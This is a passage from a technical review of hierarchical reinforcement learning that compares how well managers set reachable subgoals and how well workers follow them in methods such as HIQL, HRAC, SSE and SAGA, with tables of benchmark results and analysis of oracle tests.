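| Humanoid, large, stitch | 28 ± 3 | 22 ± 3 | 57 ± 3 | 76% | 89% |
| Humanoid, giant, stitch | 3 ± 2 | 2 ± 1 | 79 ± 3 | 71% | 94% |

Raising the discount didn't help, so the small size of the correct difference can't be the whole problem. The long chain of updates matters too. (For HIQL on the two humanoid datasets, Ahn and colleagues also give 12% and 28% in another table. The figures above are from their full results, which match the benchmark's official scores.)

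The order of the values doesn't fully explain success rates either. In the giant ant maze, HIQL ranked 91% of the pairs correctly but almost never reached the goal. OTA's ranking accuracy was only three percentage points higher, yet it reached the goal 37% of the time. A few wrong comparisons at important junctions could lower the success rate more than many elsewhere, though the percentages don't show where the errors were.

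Ahn and colleagues tried jump lengths n from 1 to 20 and found that the share of correctly ordered pairs generally rose at first, then fell as the jumps grew longer. They think too much abstraction loses information. They also acknowledge that OTA still gets the order wrong for some states, and that both k and n need tuning.

The clearest result on spacing comes from the humanoid in the giant maze, with the "navigate" dataset. With subgoals up to 100 steps ahead, HIQL succeeded 12% of the time and OTA 92%. OTA changes the values that the manager learns from, so a worker trained on subgoals at this distance apparently needed only a better manager. However, both methods combine the two levels into a single policy that chooses a subgoal and then an action. The worker has to start in the right direction from wherever it is, but it doesn't have to be able to finish the 100 steps before the subgoal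 changes.

The manager's values seem to matter less on OGBench's robot-arm tasks, which last 200 to 1,000 steps. OTA raised success from 59% to 65% with two cubes, from 23% to 26% with three, and from 50% to 54% in a scene with drawers, windows and locks. The tests on these tasks didn't include oracle subgoals, so the remaining failures could come from either the manager or the worker.

### When a better worker helps

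Park and colleagues studied the effect of distance on value estimates in a simpler setting. Their "combination lock" is a line of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained a standard Q-learning algorithm on locks with 256 to 4,096 states, once with one-step updates and once with updates that jump 64 steps. The one-step version got worse faster as the lock got longer, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning rates did little to fix this.

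Each one-step update copies part of the error in the next state's estimate, and a lock with 4,096 states needs a chain of 4,096 such updates. With 64-step jumps, the chain needs only 64 updates. The lock has no manager or worker, so it shows why distant values are unreliable but not which level of a hierarchy becomes unreliable first. In a hierarchy, the manager normally has the longer chain.

Park and colleagues distinguish this *value horizon* from the *policy horizon*, the distance over which a policy has to choose the right actions. A method can shorten either. They compared several combinations on four difficult OGBench tasks: moving eight cubes, solving a button puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and guiding the humanoid through the giant maze. SHARSA shortens both horizons. Its manager draws 32 candidate subgoals from a model trained to imitate the data and picks the one with the highest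 value. Its worker imitates what the recorded agent did on the way to a state 25 or 50 steps later. "Double SHARSA" adds a value function that the worker uses to pick the best of 32 candidate actions.

The table shows success rates in per cent for datasets of 10 million steps, with standard deviations over four runs.

| Method | Shorter horizon for | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
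|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one policy | neither | 0 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 5 ± 1 |
| Imitation, manager and worker | policy | 10 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 | 22 ± 4 |
| SAC+BC, one-step updates | neither | 0 ± 0 | 19 ± 1 | 14 ± 6 | 25 ± 5 |
| SAC+BC, multi-step updates | values | 0 ± 0 | 40 ± 9 | 16 ± 7 | 82 ± 2 |
| HIQL | policy | 0 ± 0 | 1 ± 1 | 0 ± 0 | 67 ± 3 |
| SHARSA | both | 16 ± 1 | 95 ± 2 | 57 ± 3 | 65 ± 2 |
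| Double SHARSA | both | 9 ± 1 | 97 ± 2 | 61 ± 4 | 85 ± 2 |

SAC+BC is a non-hierarchical method that combines value learning with imitation. On the cubes, every method with a single policy failed completely, even with a billion steps of data. On the puzzles, shorter chains of updates made the larger difference. Distance can therefore cause problems for the policy or the learned values, depending on the task.

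The last two rows give the most direct evidence about the worker, because SHARSA and Double SHARSA have the same kind of manager and the same spacing. In the humanoid maze, giving the worker its own value function raised success from 65% to 85%, and from 24% to 53% with only a million steps of data. So a weak worker limited the agent's success in this maze, even though Ahn and colleagues found that HIQL's manager was the main problem in similar ones. The two results are compatible because HIQL's worker learns from values, whereas SHARSA's only imitates, and imitation may not be good enough for subgoals 50 steps away when data is scarce.

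On the cubes, the worker's value function lowered success from 16% to 9%. Park and colleagues don't measure the errors in the worker's values, so the cause is unclear. They also note a weakness in SHARSA, which assumes that the recorded agent took a nearly optimal route over short segments. Wider spacing makes this weakness more serious because the agent has more opportunity to waste time in a longer segment.

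Workers can also fail at short range because of how their subgoals are encoded. The 2026 paper *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* found that workers often missed nearby subgoals given in a code learned from value estimates. The code captured how far away the subgoal was but lost information about which action to take, and moving the subgoals closer wouldn't restore that information.

### Is there a general limit?

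The available evidence doesn't point to a particular distance at which the worker fails. Ahn and colleagues tuned OTA for each task and settled on subgoals 10 steps ahead for the scene with drawers and windows, 16 to 30 for the ant and 100 for the humanoid. The humanoid's episodes are two to four times as long as the ant's, so it probably covers less ground per step. For the ant, the spacing didn't increase steadily with maze size. With the "navigate" dataset, it was 25 steps in the medium and large mazes but 16 in the giant one. These settings gave good task scores, but they don't show where the worker began to fail.

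The maximum distance also depends on the tolerance and the deadline. A worker that always covers three quarters of the distance to its subgoal can reach subgoals up to 1 unit away at a tolerance of 0.25, and up to 4 units away at a tolerance of 1.

A two-level system faces a trade-off whatever fixed spacing it uses between subgoals. Spacing them further apart shortens the manager's chain of decisions but makes the worker travel further to reach each one. Even with subgoals 50 steps apart, a 4,000-step episode contains 80 of them. Park and colleagues say that two levels only reduce the accumulation of errors, and they call for a simple way to add more levels.

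To test a worker's range directly, a researcher could keep the worker fixed and give it oracle subgoals at increasing distances. Each subgoal would stay in place until the worker reached it or a deadline passed, and the researcher would record the reach rate at several tolerances. The oracle in the maze experiment already finds the shortest route, so it could set the second, fourth or eighth cell along that route as the subgoal instead of the next one. The distance at which the reach rate dropped would then be the limit for that worker in that maze, unaffected by its manager's choices.

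## How can a manager be kept to subgoals its worker can reach?

Even if researchers knew exactly how far a worker can go, its manager could still set subgoals beyond that range. HAC discourages this by penalising the manager when the worker misses a subgoal in a test. Researchers have since looked for more precise methods.

With all of these methods, the manager may choose subgoals that are easy to reach but useless, a problem Bortkiewicz and colleagues raised about HAC's penalty. A restriction can also cut short the worker's practice, as happens when the initiation sets of options shrink. So the manager needs an incentive to set useful subgoals as well as one to avoid subgoals the worker can't reach.

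### Only subgoals within ten steps

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HRAC, which keeps the manager to subgoals that an optimal worker could reach before the manager's next decision. They measure distance in steps:

$$d(s,s')=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps until the agent first reaches } s' \text{ from } s \mid \pi\big]$$

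The minimum is over all possible policies, so the distance is the time that the best possible worker would need. The *adjacent region* of a state contains every subgoal within a distance of c, which is 10 in the experiments.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the manager loses no reward by staying inside this region. Suppose it sets a subgoal 40 steps away. An optimal worker takes a shortest route and reaches some state x when its ten steps run out. Those ten steps are also a shortest route to x, so the same actions would have been optimal if the manager had set x as the subgoal. Every distant subgoal therefore has a nearby substitute that leads to the same behaviour and reward.

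The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the worker is optimal. The last assumption matters most in practice. If an optimal worker could cover 4 units in ten steps, the constraint rules out subgoals more than 4 units away. The worker that covers only three quarters of the distance to any subgoal would then get no further than 3 units. Without the constraint, a manager could set a subgoal 5⅓ units away and get the agent to 4. HIRO's relabelling lets a manager learn to exaggerate subgoals in this way, while HRAC discourages it.

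Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to environments with random outcomes, where the constraint can cost the manager something. The cost depends on the *transition mismatch rate* μ. This compares where an optimal worker ends up when the manager sends it to g with where it would end up if the manager sent it to one of those end points instead. In a deterministic environment the two are the same and μ is zero. The two terms of their bound add up to

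$$\text{loss in value}\;\le\;\frac{\mu\, c\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where the reward at each step lies between 0 and R_max. But the manager's value can never exceed cR_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is empty once μ reaches 2(1 − γ), which is 0.02 when γ is 0.99. Since μ is the largest mismatch anywhere in the environment, a single unreliable spot could push it past that. The theorem is a good argument for the constraint in nearly deterministic simulators and gives little assurance elsewhere.

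### How HRAC learns what is adjacent

The shortest times aren't known in advance, so HRAC collects them from experience. For the ant, the program divides the floor into cells of 1 × 1 unit and keeps a table with a row and a column for every cell the ant has visited. Whenever the ant gets from one cell to another within ten steps, the program enters a 1 for that pair. Because the worker keeps changing during training, the table combines the quickest trips of many versions of the worker. With enough varied experience, the table approaches the range of an optimal worker, which may be farther than the current worker can reach.

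A table can't be used to adjust the manager by gradient descent, and it has no entries for new cells. Zhang and colleagues therefore train an *adjacency network* ψ, which turns each position into 32 numbers. Training pulls adjacent positions to within a distance of 1 from each other in this new space, and pushes all others at least 1.2 apart. Two places on either side of a wall should end up far apart. The manager then pays a penalty of

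$$\eta\,\max\big(\lVert \psi(s)-\psi(g)\rVert-1,\;0\big)$$

with η = 20 in the experiments. The penalty is zero everywhere inside the region, so it gives the manager no reason to prefer the ant's current position to a spot nine steps away. The task reward decides between them, and this is how HRAC avoids trivial subgoals.

Outside the region, the gradient of the penalty gives the direction in which to move the subgoal to make it more reachable. Zhang and colleagues found that a plain deduction of 1 from the manager's reward for every non-adjacent subgoal did worse than this penalty. They present the deduction as HAC's approach, but HAC penalises subgoals that its worker has missed in a test. The experiment therefore compares two forms of penalty, not the two systems.

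Across the two papers, Zhang and colleagues tested HRAC on two grid worlds, four ant tasks and two robot arm tasks, with five runs for each. HRAC learned faster than HIRO and reached higher final performance on all except the grid maze with frequent rewards, where the two were about equal. A version that used the true adjacency table performed about as well as the one that learned it, so errors in the network don't seem to limit HRAC's performance. The arm tasks provide no evidence about workers because they didn't use a trained one. The arm's actions already specify where the gripper should move, so the program repeated the manager's output for several steps.

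HRAC's results are again task scores, shown as learning curves. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the worker reached its subgoals. The closest evidence is a plot of the subgoals stored in the buffer for Ant Maze, in which HRAC's are nearer than HIRO's to places the ant had visited, and fewer of them are inside walls.

HRAC's network also measures distance symmetrically, so if B counts as near A, then A counts as near B. This is wrong for a robot that can drop off a ledge but can't climb back. Zhang and colleagues suggest using two separate networks in such environments. The table of cells works for positions on a floor but would become unmanageable for subgoals with many dimensions.

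### Making each level respond to the other

Luo and colleagues object to methods in which only one level adapts to the other. A manager that adapts to a weak worker may keep the agent near its starting point, while a worker that has to pursue whatever subgoals the manager sets may spend much of its training failing to reach them. Their method, BrHPO, trains both levels to lower 𝓡, the ratio of the worker's final distance from the subgoal to its initial distance.

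The manager's value estimates come from the task reward alone, but each update to its policy also tries to reduce λ₁𝓡. The worker's reward for every step of an interval becomes

$$\hat r = -D\big(\psi(s'),g\big)-\lambda_2\mathcal{R}$$

where ψ once more picks out the parts of the state that the subgoal specifies. The program can only apply the second term after the interval is over, when it has both distances. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each level responds.

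Dividing by the initial distance keeps the manager from shrinking its subgoals. A worker that always covers three quarters of the distance scores 0.25 however far away the subgoal is, so the manager gains nothing by setting closer subgoals. A worker that always ends half a unit off scores 0.5 on a subgoal 1 unit away and 0.05 on one 10 units away, which favours the distant subgoal. The ratio favours closer subgoals only if the worker's error grows faster than the distance.

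Luo and colleagues leave one loophole by setting 𝓡 to zero, the best possible score, when the subgoal is exactly where the agent is. In continuous space the manager will rarely pick that exact point, and subgoals just beside it can score badly. For example, an ant that starts 0.1 units from its subgoal and ends 0.3 units away scores 3.

Luo and colleagues also derive a bound on how much worse a learned pair of policies can be than an optimal pair, and use it to argue that both levels should reduce 𝓡. The bound contains a term that doesn't depend on the policies at all. If both levels were already optimal and 𝓡 were zero throughout, it would still allow a shortfall of

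$$\frac{8\,\gamma^{c}\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\approx 72{,}000\,r_{\max}$$

for γ = 0.99 and c = 10. No two policies can differ by more than 200 r_max under that discount, so the case for BrHPO has to rest on its experiments. In those, it had higher success rates than HIRO, HIGL and other baselines in mazes and robot-arm tasks, over five runs each. Luo and colleagues' drawings of ant mazes also show its subgoals lying closer to the agent's path than HIRO's.

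### Retraining both levels on what worked

In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) adjust both the manager and the worker without using any measure of reachability in training. Their system, ORCHID, controls a simulated robot arm from written instructions. The manager is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in stages. Given a camera image and an instruction, it produces a series of subgoals, which are pictures of how the scene should look later. The worker compares the current view with the next picture and outputs a short sequence of arm movements.

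In ORCHID, the manager and worker first learn separately from demonstrations. On CALVIN, a benchmark with 34 manipulation tasks, a person operated the arm in these demonstrations, so the manager learns to set the human's intermediate states as subgoals, which the worker may be unable to reach. ORCHID then has the pair attempt each task several times from each starting situation and keeps the first success. The manager learns to generate the states its own worker passed through in that attempt, and the worker learns to repeat the actions it took.

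A plan that leaves the arm where it is never completes a task, so the filter keeps trivial subgoals out of the training data. But the filter checks only whether the task was completed. If the worker ignores a subgoal picture and succeeds anyway, the filter still keeps the recording, and the manager's new training targets come from wherever the arm went. As in HAC's hindsight records, a missed subgoal is replaced with one the worker did reach, though only in attempts that solved the task.

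One of the CALVIN tests gives the robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before failing. The average rose from 2.69 to 4.28 after three rounds of self-training, and to 4.52 after a fourth, longer round. Some of that gain comes from having more data, so Grislain and colleagues ran a comparison in which the set of demonstrations and the set of first-round successes were the same size. They also measured how far each subgoal picture was from the camera image after the worker tried to reach it. Few other experiments report subgoal fidelity directly. The errors below are in pixel values.

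| Manager learned from | Worker learned from | Instructions completed | All five completed | Error, all subgoals | Error, last subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 2.69 | 29.0% | 12.30 | 16.73 |
| Own successes | Demonstrations | 2.45 | 24.4% | 11.42 | 14.58 |
| Demonstrations | Own successes | 2.86 | 33.4% | 12.76 | 15.60 |
| Own successes | Own successes | 2.89 | 34.7% | 12.56 | 12.80 |

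Retraining only the manager made its subgoals more reachable for the current worker, but the robot became worse at its tasks. Grislain and colleagues explain that a subgoal picture leaves out part of the situation, such as how the gripper should approach an object. The worker had learned movements that suited human-style subgoals, so it could come closer to matching the retrained manager's pictures and still fail at the task.

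Retraining both levels gave the best task score, but the average error over all subgoals was slightly higher than for the original pair. Only the error on the last subgoal clearly fell. With two other ways of comparing images, the overall error was also about the same or slightly higher. So the extra task success in the bottom row didn't come from following the whole plan more closely.

Retraining also makes the worker more specialized. When Grislain and colleagues gave it subgoals from expert recordings, the retrained worker completed 87.6% of single tasks, compared with 90.0% for the original. The method also needs some successes to learn from, so it stalls if the initial manager and worker almost never succeed together. The initial success rate can still be low. On a simpler benchmark with ten demonstrations per task, success rose from 15.6% to 72.6% over ten rounds.

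### Breaking the route into waypoints

Another approach, used in DHRL, is to let the manager set a distant subgoal and have a planner divide the route to it. The planner uses a graph of *landmarks*, which may be visited positions chosen to lie far apart or the points of a grid. Each edge is weighted by the number of steps the worker should need to cross it. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the fewest expected steps to the subgoal, and the worker receives the landmarks on it one at a time as waypoints.

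The costs usually come from the worker's value function. If the worker gets −1 for each step until it arrives, as in HIQL, the program can convert its value Q back into a number of steps d, using the formula in *Strict Subgoal Execution*:

$$d=\log_\gamma\big(1+(1-\gamma)\,Q\big)$$

With γ = 0.99, a value of −9.56 means a distance of 10 steps. Unlike HRAC's distance, which describes an optimal worker, this distance describes the current worker and changes as the worker learns.

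Like HIQL's values, the estimate is much more reliable over short distances. If Q is 1% too low, the formula gives 10.1 steps for a landmark 10 steps away, but about 321 for one 300 steps away. Thirty 10-step edges with the same error would total only 303 steps, which is a good reason to build long routes from short edges.

HIGL, a 2021 method by Kim, Seo and Shin, uses a graph of landmarks to guide the manager's choice of subgoals. It selects some landmarks to cover the visited area and others for their novelty, then plans a shortest path through them. An adjacency term like HRAC's keeps the manager's subgoals within reach while drawing them towards less explored regions.

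### Ending the episode when the worker misses

The SSE method in *Strict Subgoal Execution* combines a waypoint graph with a much harsher rule, which ends the episode if the worker fails to reach its subgoal. The manager can choose any point in the maze as a subgoal, and the worker follows waypoints until it reaches that point or fails, with no fixed decision interval.

Suppose the manager sends the ant to (0, 16), at the far end of the corridor, and the ant gets past the waypoint at (16, 8) before it flips over. The program stores two records for the manager. In one, the request for (0, 16) earned nothing and ended the episode. In the other, a request for (16, 8) succeeded and earned whatever reward the ant had collected by then. The manager learns that (0, 16) was too far and that it could safely have sent the ant to (16, 8).

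Giving the manager a return of zero when its worker fails is a penalty only if the other possible returns are positive. In SSE's tasks, the agent gets a reward of 1 or 5 for reaching a key or a goal, and nothing otherwise. In HIRO's maze, where the reward is minus the distance to the target, zero would be the best possible return, so the manager would learn to make its worker fail. Anyone using the rule there would have to change the rewards or the penalty.

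SSE discourages trivial subgoals by setting the manager's discount to 0.4 instead of the usual 0.99. Reaching the goal is worth 1 if the manager sets it as the first subgoal, 0.4 if it sets one unnecessary subgoal before it, and 0.16 if it sets two. A discount of 0.4 worked best in the paper's tests.

However, such a low discount works against reliability. A direct request that fails half the time is worth 0.5, while a detour through one intermediate subgoal is worth only 0.4, even if it never fails. With a discount of 0.99, the manager would take the detour. Strict punishment discourages requests that might fail, but a low discount also discourages safer detours, so how much risk the manager takes depends on the balance between them.

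The punishment also discourages exploration, because one early failure can make the manager avoid a region that the worker would later handle easily. SSE counters this with a separate exploration policy, which picks the final goal, the manager's current preferred choice or a rarely visited area, each a third of the time. This policy controls every episode at first, and its share then falls to 10% or 20%. The manager itself also chooses a random point in at least 10% of its decisions. All of this assumes that the boundaries of the subgoal space are known, as graph methods generally do.

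### Avoiding places where the worker fails

The shortest route may run along a wall where the ant often gets stuck. SSE therefore raises the cost of edges that lead to places with many failures:

$$\tilde d(v_1\to v_2)=d(v_1\to v_2)\times\max\big(1,\;c_d\,\rho(v_2)\big)$$

Here ρ is the share of visits to the area around v₂ that ended in failure, and c_d is a constant, set to 5 in most tasks. If 40% of visits failed, the factor is 5 × 0.4 = 2, so a 20-step edge counts as 40 steps and the planner would choose a safe detour of 30. The edge stays in the graph, so the ant can still go through a dangerous bottleneck when there is no other way.

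The formula ignores failure ratios of 20% or less. If the ratio were the chance of failing on the way into an area, a route through four areas, each with a ratio of 20%, would succeed about 41% of the time. The formula would still assign it the same cost as a route of equal length that never fails. A cost based on the probability of completing the whole route would distinguish the two.

### What SSE achieved

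*Strict Subgoal Execution* tests its method, SSE, on nine tasks with five random seeds each. Five are ant mazes, two require the ant to collect one or two keys before going to the goal, and two involve a robot arm that must get around a wall. SSE generally did better than HIRO, HRAC, HIGL, DHRL and three other graph-based methods. Some of the graph-based methods also did reasonably well in the simpler mazes. One of them, BEAG, reached 60% success in a maze with a bottleneck after 425 episodes, compared with 432 for SSE. In the one-key maze, SSE needed 1,658 episodes to reach 60%, and BEAG never did.

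Most of these tasks give no reward until the agent reaches a fixed, distant goal. HIRO and HRAC have no way to search a maze systematically, so their failures there may come from never finding the goal as much as from setting unreachable subgoals.

The ablations give better evidence for the strict rule. In the two-key maze, the ant has to visit (16, 32), then (16, 0), then (32, 0), within 3,000 steps. SSE learned to do this with three requests. When the researchers replaced strict execution with hindsight relabelling at the manager's level, the agent failed to learn the task at all. It also failed when they changed only how SSE stored the manager's experience, using an ordinary replay buffer. Both variants had some success in easier mazes.

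The paper's explanation is that the manager never learns from hindsight relabelling which subgoals to avoid. That fits the results, but the hindsight variant also went back to making decisions at fixed intervals. If it kept the discount of 0.4, a reward ten decisions away would have had a weight of about 0.0001, and that alone could have prevented learning. The result also isn't evidence against HAC as a whole, because HAC adds a penalty for missed subgoals.

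SSE has more trouble when routes change. In Ant Push, moving the block changes which paths are open. The researchers froze the edge costs once the costs had settled, to keep training stable.

The strict rule makes SSE's task scores more informative about its subgoals than most. An agent that finishes the two-key maze with three requests must have reached the first two subgoals, because a miss would have ended the episode. But the worker never had to find its own way to a distant point. The grid in the ant mazes has a landmark every 2 units, so a route from each landmark to the next would divide the 48-unit walk through the ⊃-shaped corridor into about 24 legs. If failures were independent, the worker would need to succeed on about 99.6% of the legs to complete 90% of such walks. That would be very reliable control over 2 units at a time, but it wouldn't show how far the same worker would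 get without the graph and with the end of the corridor as its only subgoal.

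## Does success at the task show that the worker follows its subgoals?

Success at the task usually doesn't show that the worker follows its subgoals. In most systems, the agent can solve the task even if the worker misses nearly every subgoal, and it can fail even if the worker comes close to them. SSE is an exception because it ends the episode when the worker misses a subgoal.

### Four combinations of success and fidelity

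Few papers measure both task success and how reliably the worker reaches its subgoals. *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (Wang, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2022) measures both for HIRO, HRAC and its own method, SAGA. SAGA assumes that the current worker can reach the relabelled subgoals in the replay buffer, so it trains the manager to set subgoals like them. An extra network learns to distinguish the manager's new subgoals from the relabelled ones, and the manager learns to set subgoals that the network can't distinguish from them.

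The table gives the share of successful episodes after five million steps and the average distance between each subgoal and the ant's position when its time ran out. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| | Ant Maze | Ant Maze, sparse reward | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA, task success | 93% | 92% | 72% | 47% |
| SAGA, distance from subgoal | 2.79 | 2.13 | 2.62 | 2.49 |
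| HRAC, task success | 83% | 75% | 6% | 11% |
| HRAC, distance from subgoal | 3.41 | 4.38 | 4.95 | 4.10 |
| HIRO, task success | 54% | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| HIRO, distance from subgoal | 10.74 | 14.14 | 9.38 | 11.40 |

An agent can succeed at a task without following its subgoals closely. HIRO did not stay close to its subgoals in either Ant Maze or Ant Push. It missed them by more in Ant Maze, yet it solved that task in 54% of episodes and did not solve Ant Push. SAGA solved Ant Maze while staying fairly close to its subgoals.

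HRAC in Ant Push is the closest example of the opposite case, in which the worker follows a bad plan. It missed its subgoals by about half as much as HIRO but succeeded at the task only 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe its subgoals as relatively reasonable to reach, but they often led the ant straight towards the target, where the block gets in the way. HRAC also missed its subgoals by slightly less in Ant Fall than in the sparse maze, although its success rate was 11% in Ant Fall and 75% in the maze.

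A worker that misses its subgoal by almost five units is hardly following it, though. HIQL is a clearer example of a worker that follows its subgoals, because it could walk to nearby ones but its manager often chose the wrong ones. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) treats this as a structural flaw in two-level systems, in which the low-level policy "blindly executes" a mistaken subgoal and no longer takes the final goal into account. But someone who wants to steer the agent through its subgoals would want the worker to behave this way.

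SAGA's and HRAC's smaller misses may come from easier subgoals rather than better workers, because both methods encourage their managers to set subgoals within reach. HIRO's 14.14 in the sparse maze is odd because its standard error over ten runs is 0.0. If the manager could set subgoals up to 10 units away along each axis, as in the original HIRO, the farthest subgoal would be √200 ≈ 14.14 units away. An ant that never moved would miss that subgoal by the same distance, but these agents must have moved, because they reached the target in 29% of episodes.

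### A manager that aims past the target

An agent can even succeed every time while missing every subgoal. Suppose an ant has to walk 24 units east in four intervals and finish within 1 unit of the target. Its worker always covers three quarters of the distance to a subgoal. A manager trained on HIRO's relabelled records can learn to compensate by setting each subgoal 8 units ahead:

| Decision | Ant starts at | Subgoal | Ant stops at | Miss |
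|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 26 | 24 | 2 |

With a tolerance of 1 unit, the worker reaches 0% of its subgoals, but task success is 100%. The task reward doesn't train the manager to set different subgoals, because the ant ends exactly where it should.

The manager could instead set its subgoals where the ant ought to stop, at 6, 12, 18 and 24. These subgoals would look more sensible to an observer, but the ant would stop at about 4.5, 10.1, 16.0 and 22.0. It would finish two units short of the target and fail the task.

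### Why do hierarchical agents succeed?

A worker that follows good subgoals is only one possible explanation for a high score. In their 2019 study, Nachum and colleagues pointed out that a single policy can in principle be optimal when the agent observes everything relevant, so it isn't obvious why a hierarchy should help. Yet agents with a single policy made almost no progress on four ant tasks that HIRO could learn. The researchers considered four main explanations:

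- The manager's decisions each cover several steps, so information about rewards passes back through fewer updates.
- Random subgoals last for several steps, so they carry the ant further than noise that changes at every step.
- The value of moving two units east may be easier to learn than the value of a particular set of joint torques.
- Trying out random positions may be a better way to explore than trying out random torques.

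The first and third concern training, and the others concern exploration. Changing the decision interval had only modest effects, so Nachum and colleagues next separated training from exploration. They ran an ordinary single-policy agent, called a *shadow agent*, alongside HIRO. The shadow agent drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. It could benefit from HIRO's exploration but had to learn from joint torques instead of subgoals.

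The shadow agent performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze, provided that it learned from *multi-step rewards*, as HTB does. Three steps worked best:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\; r_t+r_{t+1}+r_{t+2}+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+3},\pi(s_{t+3})\big)$$

An ordinary agent that used multi-step rewards without HIRO's data still made almost no progress. But the shadow agent's results suggest that once an agent has good experience, choosing subgoals doesn't make the task much easier to learn.

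The shadow agent still depended on a hierarchy to collect some of that experience. Nachum and colleagues therefore designed two ways to explore without a manager. In *Explore & Exploit*, one policy learns to maximise the task reward and another learns to reach randomly generated goals. Every few steps, the program picks one of them to control the ant, choosing the goal-reaching policy 20% of the time. Both learn from the same replay buffer. *Switching Ensemble* trains five policies on the task reward, without goals, and picks one at random every few steps.

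These agents performed about as well as the hierarchical ones, except that Explore & Exploit fell behind at pushing a block through a maze and Switching Ensemble fell behind on Ant Push. Keeping the same policy in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration. In a 2008 study of options, Jong, Hester and Stone had also found that exploration was a key benefit, but that it depended on specially designed options and a lot of prior knowledge about the task.

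Nachum and colleagues tested one more explanation, modularity, by merging the separate networks for different policies into a single network with several outputs. Both hierarchical and non-hierarchical agents performed worse, especially HIRO and Explore & Exploit. Separate networks may therefore help for reasons unrelated to a manager's instructions.

The study covers only a few designs and four ant tasks, and the researchers caution that other settings may give different results. They also didn't test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks. Such transfer might be where a worker that reliably reaches many subgoals is most useful.

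In Explore & Exploit, the policy that learns the task never receives a subgoal. The policy that explores receives goals, but it could stop two units short of every one and still take the ant to many different places. HIRO's worker may follow its subgoals well, but a good score on these tasks can't show that.

### What a task score is worth as evidence

How much a success shows depends on how often agents with unreliable workers also succeed. Suppose that 95% of agents with reliable workers solve a maze, and so do 80% of agents with unreliable ones. If half of all agents have reliable workers, the share among the successful ones is

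$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80}\approx 0.54$$

which is barely higher than before the test. If only 5% of agents with unreliable workers could solve the maze, the share would be 95%. A task score is therefore better evidence of control when a missed subgoal makes the whole task fail. An open maze with a wide target and plenty of time is a poor test, because the ant can miss many subgoals and still arrive.

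As with FuN, a score is harder to interpret when the worker receives the task reward. In one unreviewed student project from 2026, HIRO had a success rate near zero at picking up a cube with a simulated robot arm, while a single policy solved the task. The students also compared two hierarchical runs that were identical except for the weight on the task reward in the worker's training. The run that kept this weight at 0.5 solved the task, while the run that gradually reduced it to zero never did.

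The students concluded that the manager contributed little. But their experiment changed the worker's reward and not the subgoals, so it can't distinguish a manager that sets useless subgoals from a worker that can't reach useful ones.

### Replacing the manager with an oracle

An *oracle test* can help distinguish these faults. It keeps the trained worker but replaces the manager's choices with subgoals taken from a route known to lead to success. If the agent succeeds much more often, the manager's subgoals were probably the main problem. If it still fails, the worker can't carry out even a good plan.

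HIQL's worker passed this test in long mazes. The manager and worker learn by the same form of weighted imitation. Since this method had evidently worked for the worker, Ahn and colleagues looked for the fault in the manager's value estimates.

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) applied the test to a system that plans with LeWorldModel, a learned world model. In one task, PushT, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The original system has no hierarchy. It generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps the best ones and searches again around them. On PushT, this system succeeded 94.0% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away in a recorded demonstration, but only 52.7% at 50 steps and 18.0% at 75.

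The researchers left this planner unchanged and added a manager, hoping that subgoals would help with distant goals. The manager searches over *macro-actions*, which are codes of 32 numbers that each summarise up to 15 steps of movement. It looks for a sequence whose predicted final state is close to the goal, then passes the first predicted state to the original planner as a subgoal.

At a distance of 50 steps, this lowered success from 52.7% to 38.7%. When Caselli and colleagues replaced the manager's subgoals with real future states from the demonstrations, success rose to 73.3 ± 4.2%. The better subgoals removed more than half of the failures, although some of the gap could come from different planner settings, because the 38.7% was the best result in a separate sweep of those settings. About a quarter of episodes still failed with the real future states as subgoals.

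To find out why the manager's subgoals were poor, Caselli and colleagues compared its predictions with the recorded future states at two successive stages. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| | Correct previous state and recorded macro-actions | Recorded macro-actions only | Macro-actions chosen by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.347 |
| Second stage | 0.104 | 0.216 | 0.011 |

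With recorded macro-actions, the errors were fairly small and grew from one stage to the next, as expected. When the manager chose the macro-actions, the first-stage error was more than four times as large, but the second-stage error was tiny. The manager had found macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal, but the intermediate state predicted for them was a bad target.

The manager chose its macro-actions to make the predicted end match the goal, so the tiny second-stage error isn't evidence of accurate prediction. The large first-stage error isn't conclusive either, because a valid route that differed from the recorded one would also count as an error. But images made from the subgoals were blurry and didn't match positions the agent could reach. Together with the oracle result, this is good evidence that the manager was the main problem.

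The results of the remedy support that diagnosis. Restricting the manager's search to macro-actions similar to those in the training data raised success to 48.7%. Making the manager commit to its first sequence of subgoals, without restricting the search, gave 42.0%. Doing both gave 64.0% with the same low-level planner. At 75 steps, however, committing to a sequence was worse than replanning. Under the restricted search, committing succeeded 22.0% of the time and replanning 32.7%.

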